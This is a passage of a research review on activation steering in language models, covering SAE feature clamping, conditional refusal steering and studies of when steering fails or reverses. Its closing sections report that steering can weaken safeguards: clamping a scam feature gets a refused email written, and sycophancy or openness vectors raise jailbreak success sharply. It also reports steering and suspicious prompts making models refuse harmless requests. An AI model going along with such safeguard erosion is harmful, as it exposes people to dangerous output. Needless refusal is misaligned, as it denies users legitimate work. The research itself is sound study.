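‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

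The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with as few features as possible.

The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

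To work out what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most. One feature responded strongly to almost nothing but the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the text was in English, Japanese or Russian. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

To steer with a feature, they "clamped" it, which means fixing its value at some number k. If the rest of the activation stays the same, this is another form of steering:

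h′ = h + (k − fᵢ)dᵢ

The researchers set k as a multiple of the highest value they had seen the feature take. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports these effects, among others:

| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | It prints an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | It gives the result that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
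| Sycophantic praise | 5 × maximum | It calls a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 × maximum | It writes a scam email that it would otherwise refuse to write |
| AI assistant | −2 × maximum | It says that it is a person |

The code feature is the most impressive of these because turning the same direction up and down produced opposite and sensible effects. It was also fairly specific, responding to the misspelling "rihgt" in three programming languages but not in English prose. All of these, however, are single demonstrations that use values well outside the range the team had observed. They show that the features can influence the output, but not how often steering works or what role a feature plays at its normal values.

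Anthropic then gave the public 24 hours to try a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

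Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, contrasted the method with prompting and fine-tuning and called it a "precise, surgical change". That describes the intervention fairly, since it altered one feature, but not the effect on the answers, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions whether or not it was relevant. Anthropic later described its steering experiments as qualitative and said it still had to find out whether the technique reliably changes behaviour on quantitative evaluations.

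*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents efficiency as the main advantage of SAEs over older steering methods. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it happens once and yields millions of features, and finding a relevant one usually takes only a few well-chosen prompts. However, those features may not include the concept a researcher wants. When dlouapre tried to build an Eiffel Tower version of the demonstration with a public SAE for Llama 3.1, the model's middle layer had only one feature that clearly referred to the tower. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAE steering to safety, clamping features linked to refusal so that the model refuses more unsafe requests.

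### Steering only some inputs

A refusal vector applied to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method that applies the vector only to certain kinds of prompt. It uses a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c, which is used to detect the prompts that should trigger v.

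1. Build v from harmless instructions followed by typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). The team combined 100 instructions with 100 openings of each kind.
2. Build c from harmful and harmless prompts. The team generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a harmless instruction.
3. Search for the layer and threshold at which c best separates the two kinds of prompt.
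4. When a new prompt arrives, compare its activation h with c at that layer. If the result is on the right side of the threshold, add v at later layers from then on.

In its basic form, the comparison is

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

which is 1 when h lies exactly along c, in either direction, and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The steering step is then h′ = h + f(s)αv, where f(s) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

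The search also determines which side of the threshold counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model, the best rule was to steer when s fell below 0.048 at layer 7. Harmful prompts were less similar to the "harmful" vector c than harmless ones were, which suggests that c separates the training data but doesn't directly measure harm.

The researchers tested the method on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones:

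| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, with CAST | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

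The test was probably easy for the detector. The harmful prompts in training and testing covered the same categories, and the harmless prompts in both came from Alpaca, so the detector could have partly learned to recognize which collection a prompt came from. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would have been a harder test.

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions into rules, such as refusing a prompt if it contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing a comparison restricts a model to one subject, so a health assistant, for example, can be made to refuse everything else. This restriction worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others, and in most categories it was more effective than instructing the model in the prompt. Rules that added refusal for some subjects while removing it for others tended to interfere with each other.

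Researchers soon applied the idea beyond refusal. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition vector to detect whether an argument is logically valid, and sets the sign of the steering strength accordingly. A variant of this method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15 percentage points. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) builds a different vector from each input's content. CAST remains a common point of comparison, most recently in *PatchBench*, an October 2026 study of collateral damage.

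### What the methods share, and what they cost

All these methods keep steering's advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged. They also follow the steps that organise Wehner and colleagues' survey, in the same order: identify how the model represents a concept, choose a mathematical form for that representation, and use it to control the model. The methods differ most in how much preparation they need.

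| Method | Data | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors | Worked examples of a task | No gradient descent, but a search over every attention head |
| In-context vectors | Pairs of inputs and desired outputs | No gradient descent, but a search for a good strength |
| BiPO | Questions with two opposite answers | Gradient descent on one vector per behaviour |
| LoReFT | A fine-tuning dataset | Gradient descent on small matrices for each task |
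| SAE features | Large amounts of unlabelled text | One expensive training run, then a search for features |
| CAST | Contrasting prompts and contrasting answers | No gradient descent, but a search for the layer and threshold |

In 2023, Turner and colleagues presented activation addition as steering without optimisation. BiPO and LoReFT do require optimisation, with a separate training run for each new behaviour or task. SAEs need to be trained only once, but few groups outside large companies have the resources to do this for a model like Claude. The other three methods technically avoid optimisation, although choosing the heads for a function vector in GPT-J takes 448 runs of the model for every shuffled prompt. CAST needs less compute, since Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour, most of it spent on the search.

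BiPO and LoReFT require training, so a fair evaluation should compare them with LoRA as well as with steering vectors made from two words or a set of multiple-choice questions. Anyone with the data and computing time to train one of them could train a LoRA instead.

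## Why steering works on some inputs and fails or reverses on others

Most of the results so far are averages over many questions, which can rise even when some answers move the wrong way. The early papers on steering vectors did not report how often that happens. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured it for contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues. On several sets of questions, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction almost half the time.

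### A slope for every question

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour or attitude, such as power-seeking, religious belief or an interest in music. Most sets had 1,000 questions written by a language model. They built each steering vector from 40% of a set, used 10% to choose settings and kept the other half for testing. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

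Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For each question, the researchers took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

If the model chooses only between these two answers, each has a probability of 50% when m = 0. The researchers preferred m to the probability because a probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same push looks smaller when the model is already nearly certain.

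They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength adds about 2 to m. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and the question is anti-steerable.

Suppose three questions all start at m = 0 and have slopes of +3, +1 and −1. Their average slope is +1, just as it would be if every question had a slope of +1. At a steering strength of 1, the probabilities of the three answers go from 50% to 95%, 73% and 27%, so the average rises from 50% to 65%. Panickssery and colleagues' tables would show this as a gain of 15 points, even though one of the three probabilities fell.

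### What the averages had hidden

Slopes varied widely within every set and included negative values. In the sets that were easiest to steer, such as one about accepting a new, neutral goal, most questions had slopes around a single peak. In sets with a low median slope, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

One of the behaviours with two clusters was preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, although Panickssery and colleagues' average for it had looked like a clear success.

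Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that what people regard as one behaviour may correspond to several in the model. They largely ruled out a badly chosen layer, because when they repeated the search for the best layer on the sets that steered worst, the result stayed the same for almost all of them.

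These results all come from multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues justify the format by citing earlier evidence that a model's choice of letter generally agrees with what it writes, but the evidence is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector changed the model's letter choices but not its free text, and Cao and colleagues found that a model often contradicts the letter it has been given. The share of anti-steerable inputs in ordinary conversation could therefore be higher or lower than in these tests.

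### The letter A and the word "yes"

Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. On some datasets the vector worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled B, and on others when it was labelled A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" generally worked better.

A simple example shows how this could produce two clusters. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 1 to m because of the behaviour and also adds 2 to the logit of the answer labelled B. The slope is then 1 + 2 = +3 when B shows the behaviour and 1 − 2 = −1 when A does. If each letter shows the behaviour half the time, the average slope is +1 and half the questions are anti-steerable.

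Tan and colleagues had tried to prevent this bias. In their training questions, A and B marked the answer showing the behaviour equally often, as did "Yes" and "No", so the labels should have cancelled out in the subtraction. The bias appeared anyway, and they do not know why.

They call this a steerability bias to distinguish it from the familiar tendency of language models to favour one letter. A constant preference for A shifts the line up or down by the same amount at every steering strength, but leaves its slope unchanged. The usual remedy, correcting the letters' probabilities, therefore does not help.

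Answer labels explained a large share of the variation in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Steering is useful for free text rather than multiple-choice tests, and free text has no answer letters, but removing the letters may not remove the other causes of failure. Free text also has incidental features of its own, such as length and formality, and researchers can only balance the ones they think of.

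### The same questions under a different prompt

Anyone who deploys a steering vector will use it with prompts its makers never saw. Tan and colleagues tested vectors on unfamiliar prompts by adding one sentence to the system prompt or the user's message. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, the sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. They also combined a system prompt that encouraged a behaviour with a user message that discouraged it, and the reverse.

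Vectors that worked well under the original prompt generally worked well under the new ones. The rank correlation between the sets' steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the sets kept the same order. Average steerability fell under the new prompts, especially for Qwen.

This result is encouraging for users and for the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts that a direction keeps its meaning everywhere. But a single added sentence is only a small step away from the training examples, and the questions after it were of the same kind as before. Tan and colleagues point out that success close to the training examples is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since even a curved function looks straight over a short enough distance.

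Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, though the correlations were weak (absolute values of 0.26 for Llama 2 and 0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues found similar agreement when they added a small Gemma model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The differences between datasets are therefore unlikely to come from a fault in one model. But all the models answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether steerability depends on the behaviour or on the questions used to test it.

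### Further tests in 2024

Itamar Pres and colleagues argued in October 2024 that people relied too much on striking examples to judge steering. They built an evaluation that accounted for how likely the model was to produce each text, not just which texts it wrote. It also measured different behaviours on a common scale and included baselines. On this evaluation, CAA was less effective for several behaviours than originally reported.

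Madeline Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which both compress worked examples into a vector. Function vectors did well on tasks that apply a rule, such as translation, but on changing a text's sentiment they steered away from the requested sentiment. Reversals are therefore not limited to CAA or to answer letters. In-context vectors did poorly at applying rules but were better suited to broad changes such as sentiment, although their results varied a good deal.

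In November 2024, several researchers who had worked on these studies reviewed the evidence together. They complained that each new method came with its own test data, on which it did well, and that most tests were far from how people use language models. They wanted evaluations with longer conversations and open-ended questions, a theory of when steering should work, and reports of damage to the model's other abilities.

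They conceded that steering may still be effective for particular uses, such as refusal. Vectors that work on questions like those they came from tend to keep working in other settings, so a developer can assess a vector fairly easily by trying it in a few contexts. This is sensible advice provided the developer counts reversals as well as measuring the average effect, because a vector with slopes of +3, +1 and −1 would pass a test of the average.

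### Do the contrast pairs agree?

Tan and colleagues had not explained why some behaviours are so much harder to steer. One possibility was that the training prompts did not bring out the behaviour clearly enough. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using 36 of the same sets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. The first was the original format, which ends with the answer. The other six put an instruction, five worked examples or both before the question, with or without the answer at the end.

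All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly better than the others. With any of them, steering at a strength of 1 lowered m for roughly a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set. (Braun and colleagues compare only strengths of 0 and 1, while Tan and colleagues fit a line through seven, so the two studies may classify some questions differently.)

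Vectors made from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So the prompt types did not all recover a single "correct" direction for a behaviour, yet vectors in quite different directions were about equally effective.

Agreement among the contrast pairs predicted how well steering worked. The researchers measured it by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. Sets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

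The toy example at the start of the report had two pairs, with differences of (2,0,−1) and (2,0,1). Their average is v = (2,0,0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with v. If the noise were six times as large, the differences would be (2,0,−6) and (2,0,6). The average would still be (2,0,0), but each similarity would fall to 0.32, so v would describe both pairs poorly.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (completed in June 2025 and published in February 2026), indicates how large the disagreement is. It divides the length of each difference by the length of the final vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the final vector is shorter and the ratio is larger. The ratio was typically about 2 in the sets that steered best and above 4 in those that steered worst. If all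 the differences in a set were equally long, these ratios would correspond to average similarities to the final vector of 0.5 and less than 0.25. This suggests that even the best vectors match their own training pairs only moderately well.

A second predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. The thesis projects all the activations onto the steering direction and computes

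d′ = (difference between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

In the toy example, the readings were 2 and 4 with the behaviour and 0 and 2 without it. The averages differ by 2 and the spread (standard deviation) is 1, so d′ = 2. When d′ is high, an activation's position along the line shows which answer the model was given. When the groups overlap heavily, moving an activation along the line is less likely to change how later layers process it. Steering worked better on sets with a higher d′.

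The thesis also tested two standard classifiers, which find the direction that best separates the groups. They separated the activations with little or no overlap, even in sets that steered badly. But they were separating the same 1,000 activations they had been fitted to, in 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, even randomly chosen ones, so the result doesn't show that a better steering direction was available.

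### What the predictors explain

According to the thesis, steering fails when one fixed direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. On this view, the bias towards particular answer letters is a special case, in which pairs with the target at A and pairs with the target at B give different directions.

Results in the thesis also partly rule out one of Tan and colleagues' suggestions. For most sets, a vector made from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500, so more questions of the same kind would have changed the vector very little.

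The thesis describes its evidence as correlational, and one of its results counts against the idea that agreement between pairs causes steering to succeed. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the pairs agree much more closely. When these prompts left out the answer at the end, ten pairs were enough for most sets to produce almost the same vector as 500. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. One plausible reason is that every pair now contained the same two instructions, which added the same component to every difference, so some of the agreement may have come from this artefact rather than from the behaviour. The comparison may also have put these vectors at a slight disadvantage, since the test questions used the original format.

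A set of questions that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others, but this did not hold for individual questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the questions that responded best to one vector tended to respond worst to the other. An input that is anti-steerable with one vector may therefore move in the intended direction with another vector for the same behaviour.

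The thesis's conclusion that better training data probably cannot solve the problem therefore looks too strong. Its seven prompt types varied the wording but all used the same questions, so it did not test whether better questions would help. The results also come from one method, one model from 2023 and multiple-choice tests. They support using agreement and separation as warning signs before deploying a vector, but a good score does not guarantee that the vector will work.

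### The same method on other models

Tan and colleagues found that different models are easy to steer towards the same things. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found much less consistency when they re-tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's final prediction with the one an earlier layer would have made and favours tokens whose probability has grown in between, without changing any activations. DoLa was originally tested only on the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using the best settings they could find for each. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It stayed the same on five of the other eight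 models and fell on three, with the largest drop, from 44% to 39%, on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.

They also found that the original paper left out a step that turns the adjusted scores back into probabilities. Including it roughly halved LLaMA-7B's gain on another TruthfulQA measure.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. But in most of the models examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same late layer. Earlier layers in those models therefore contain little information that could help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

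The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. The task vector method, introduced by Roee Hendel and colleagues in 2023, is simpler. It takes an activation from a prompt with examples and substitutes it for the activation at the same layer in a prompt without any. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They compared the model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when given five examples.

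The table shows how many combinations of a model and a task reached a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because they use the layer that gave the best result for each model and task. For the second row, the researchers also tried up to 1,024 attention heads and strengths up to 64. Even then, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy.

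The search also weakens the idea behind function vectors, that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task. Todd and colleagues needed only 10 heads in GPT-J. On the capital-cities task in one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads than the other tasks.

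Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why models differ so much. Layer counts, vocabulary sizes and other architectural features showed no clear pattern. They suspected that a second stage of training, now common, might matter, but the one model whose intermediate versions they could examine behaved much the same before and after it. The later training that turns base models into chat models improved results with function vectors but worsened them with task vectors.

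This does not directly contradict Tan and colleagues, who tested a different method on only four models and compared how their datasets ranked, not the size of the effect. The same behaviour can be the easiest to steer in two models even if one of them responds much less to steering on every behaviour. But the result does mean that success on one or two models, the usual evidence in early papers, is a poor guide to whether a method will work on the next one.

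### Changing the strength to suit the input

If the same vector helps on one input and harms on another, an obvious response is to stop applying it equally to both. CAST, described in the previous section, does this crudely by switching the vector on or off. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength vary continuously. Their method, CLAS, replaces the fixed strength α with a number computed from the activation itself:

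h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

The direction d comes from contrasting examples, as in ordinary steering, and stays fixed. Training adjusts only c and b, separately for each layer, to make the desired answers more likely. The steering strength can therefore vary by layer and token.

The strength can also be negative, which matters for anti-steerable inputs. With slopes of +3, +1 and −1, a strength of 1 moves m the wrong way on the third question, while strengths of 1, 1 and −1 would change m by +3, +1 and +1. But this works only if the third question's need for a negative strength can be detected from the activation.

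The equation resembles the single-direction version of LoReFT, except that LoReFT also learns the direction. Hsu and colleagues keep a direction that can also detect the concept. In their tests, directions learned by fine-tuning detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

The tests of CLAS covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation, writing code in C++ instead of Python, and answering requests the model would normally refuse. They used one Qwen 2.5 model and three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, CLAS found the direction from up to 200 labelled prompts and learned the strength from only ten worked answers. Each model then wrote full answers to 50 new prompts, which is a more realistic test than choosing between A and B.

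CLAS did better than steering at a fixed strength in nearly every combination of model and task. It had the highest average score on every model with each of three methods for finding the steering direction, including the difference in means. This is good evidence that steering vectors can do more than a fixed strength allows.

The same experiments also show that varying the strength is not enough. Another adaptive method, DSAS, uses a classifier to decide how strongly to apply the vector to each input. It did no better than a fixed strength, and sometimes did worse. Hsu and colleagues think this is because DSAS multiplies the classifier's output by one number shared by all layers, so it cannot adjust each layer separately. They ran DSAS themselves, and its inventors might get better results with it.

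CLAS can also steer two parts of one answer in opposite directions, which no single fixed strength can do. In one example, it made the text in one field of a structured document more positive and the text in another more negative, while leaving the format and a third field intact.

It is harder to tell how far CLAS solves the problem that Tan and colleagues found. Hsu and colleagues measure average success on each task, which can rise even if the number of reversed inputs doesn't fall. The thesis gives some reason for doubt, since it attributes the problem to training differences that point in different directions and finds that their lengths vary little within a set. But this is not strong evidence against adjusting the strength, because the length of a training difference is not the same as the strength a new input needs.

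On several tasks, CLAS could steer with a random direction or a single neuron at each layer, though directions taken from labelled examples usually worked better. The learned strengths must therefore account for part of the effect, so success with CLAS is weaker evidence that the model represents the behaviour along the chosen direction.

### Beyond a fixed direction

Like the 2024 review, Braun and colleagues recommend looking at methods that do more than add a constant vector. The thesis also suggests that behaviours that steer badly may have non-linear representations. That is possible, but the failures do not establish it, because a behaviour might depend on several linear directions, or the contrast pairs might have picked out the wrong one. CLAS adds a change that is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so non-linear representations are not needed to explain its gains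 either.

Operations more complicated than adding a vector have not reliably worked better. Xenos and colleagues found that angular steering did far worse than CAA at making models express emotions. The best method in their comparison still adds a vector, with incidental features filtered out. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steering problems arose partly because the vector also encoded answer letters.

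## What steering does to a model's other abilities and safeguards

A steering vector that changes its target behaviour as intended on most inputs can still make the model write less well, lose some of its knowledge, or become easier to persuade to help with something dangerous. Researchers have measured all three effects since 2024, and the damage to safeguards is the easiest to miss.

### Overlap and unfamiliar activations

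Steering has side effects partly because a steering vector overlaps with the directions of other concepts. The unintended change is proportional to the steering strength, so even weak steering causes some.

The other cause is that adding a large vector produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. At a steering strength of α, the steered activation has length √(100 + 4α²), which is 10.2 at a strength of 1, 14.1 at 5 and 22.4 at 10. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, so at these strengths the original activation enters the next step at 98%, 71% and 45% of its usual size.

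Steering at every token makes both problems worse. To predict the next word, the model uses attention to combine many altered activations, and it continues from text it wrote while steered. If the researcher steers at several layers, the additions also accumulate in the residual stream.

Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, compared the benefit of steering with the loss of fluency, measured by perplexity. They report that the effect on the target grows linearly with steering strength, while perplexity grows exponentially with the square of the strength. If a strength of 1 raised perplexity by 10%, a strength of 2 would raise it by 46% and a strength of 3 by 136%, while the effect on the target would only double and triple. They therefore proposed a score that divides the effect on the target by the effect on perplexity, so that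 a method can't score higher simply by using more strength.

They also tried to steer towards appropriateness, which meant answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. This failed because the vector overlapped with compliance, the tendency to do whatever the user asks.

### The cost in conversation

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to protect the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model against jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer past a model's safeguards. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on good and bad answers to harmful requests. They added it at every token in 21 of the model's 32 layers. They checked for side effects with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

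The table also includes a version of the model that they retrained to tolerate steering.

| Model | Steering strength | Success of ordinary jailbreaks | Success of a stronger attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Retrained | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
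| Retrained | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Retrained | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At the highest steering strength, the original model lost 1.86 points on MT-Bench, and most of the stronger attacks still worked. Stickland and colleagues write that steering sometimes hurts performance about as much as halving the computing power used to train the model, and give a one-point drop as an example.

Some of the loss may come from excessive caution rather than damaged abilities. Instructing the model to be suspicious in its system prompt cut the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks to 11.6%, but also lowered its MT-Bench score to 3.54 because it refused too many harmless requests. A vector that encourages refusal could have the same effect.

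### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues' remedy, KL-then-steer, trains the model to answer ordinary questions as if nobody were steering it.

1. Pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger, and compute a vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences.
2. Add the vector at a random strength, positive or negative, while the model processes an ordinary question.
3. Adjust a LoRA to bring the steered model's next-token probabilities closer to those of the original, unsteered model.
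4. Leave the vector out of some training batches, so that the model also keeps its abilities when unsteered.

The quantity to minimise is the average, over vectors v and questions x, of

KL( P_new(· | x, with v added) ‖ P_original(· | x) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Steering still worked on jailbreak prompts after this training, which might have been expected to cancel steering's benefits too. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to training only on ordinary questions, which did not teach the model to ignore vectors on prompts as unusual as jailbreaks.

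Retraining works well at moderate steering strengths. At a strength of 0.5, the retrained model scored 0.38 points higher on MT-Bench than the original at the same strength, recovering most of the loss from steering, though the stronger attack succeeded slightly more often. At 0.75, it resisted both kinds of attack exactly as well as the original but recovered only about a quarter of the loss. With a vector against sycophancy, the same retrained model chose the user's suggested answer 45% less often, and its accuracy rose.

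The researchers claim in the abstract that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks. The method combines the retrained model with light steering and a second LoRA fine-tuned to prefer harmless answers. In their main results, it lowers the attack success rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of a third. The second LoRA alone lowers it to 14.3%, so retraining and steering add little.

They also tried steering only the prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe, which is similar to conditional steering. The classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so steering did not lower performance on them. The original model with this classifier did about as well as the retrained model without one. That makes the classifier an attractive alternative, although it flagged only 70% of the prompts in the jailbreak test and roughly doubled the memory needed.

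### Biases nobody had targeted

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet more systematically than the Golden Gate demonstration had. The team chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or PubMedQA, a biomedical research test. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team.

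Even at strengths between −5 and 5, steering changed answers on subjects that seemed unrelated to the feature. Going from the bottom to the top of that range with a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9 points.

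This pattern fits the two causes of damage. Overlap can change related answers at strengths too low to push activations far from normal, while general knowledge suffers only at higher strengths. A range of strengths that preserves MMLU scores may therefore still affect other behavior. Anthropic also points out that researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, which don't determine its effect when amplified.

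Some of the broad effects were beneficial. Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on that test.

The study covered 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. It estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, which made the results noisy. The team also steered the model while it read the question, which may have added side effects that steering only during the answer would avoid. In a preliminary comparison, prompts had unintended effects of similar size on questions about abortion and immigration, so such effects are not unique to steering.

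*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, more cautious by turning up its refusal features. The steering also made the model refuse more harmless prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model did not refuse any questions in those tests, so refusals don't seem to explain the lower scores.

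### Safeguards under attack

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary vectors from contrastive activation addition weaken a model's refusals. The study applied vectors for nine behaviours with no explicit connection to refusal, such as sycophancy and openness, to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful requests, both as plain questions and inside two simple jailbreaks.

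On plain requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, increases often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. The paper reports these differences between success rates as percentages rather than percentage points.

A behaviour's name was a poor guide to whether steering towards it would make a model more or less safe. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, since both suggest going along with the user. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which sounds dangerous, made the model safer. Reversing the sign of the steering strength roughly reversed each effect.

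The vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, better predicted the change in attack success. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks easier. With one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model had no such relationship for that jailbreak but had a strong one in the other tests.

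Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction, because the same cosine similarity went with larger changes in the bigger Qwen models. But cosine similarity ignores length, so longer vectors, relative to the refusal direction's influence, could also explain the larger changes in those models.

To test whether overlap causes the damage, the researchers removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with this one direction is therefore a much better predictor of which vectors are dangerous than an explanation of why they are. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they removed.

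Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried to reduce these refusals with five steering methods on four models. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they included examples of such refusals in the training data.

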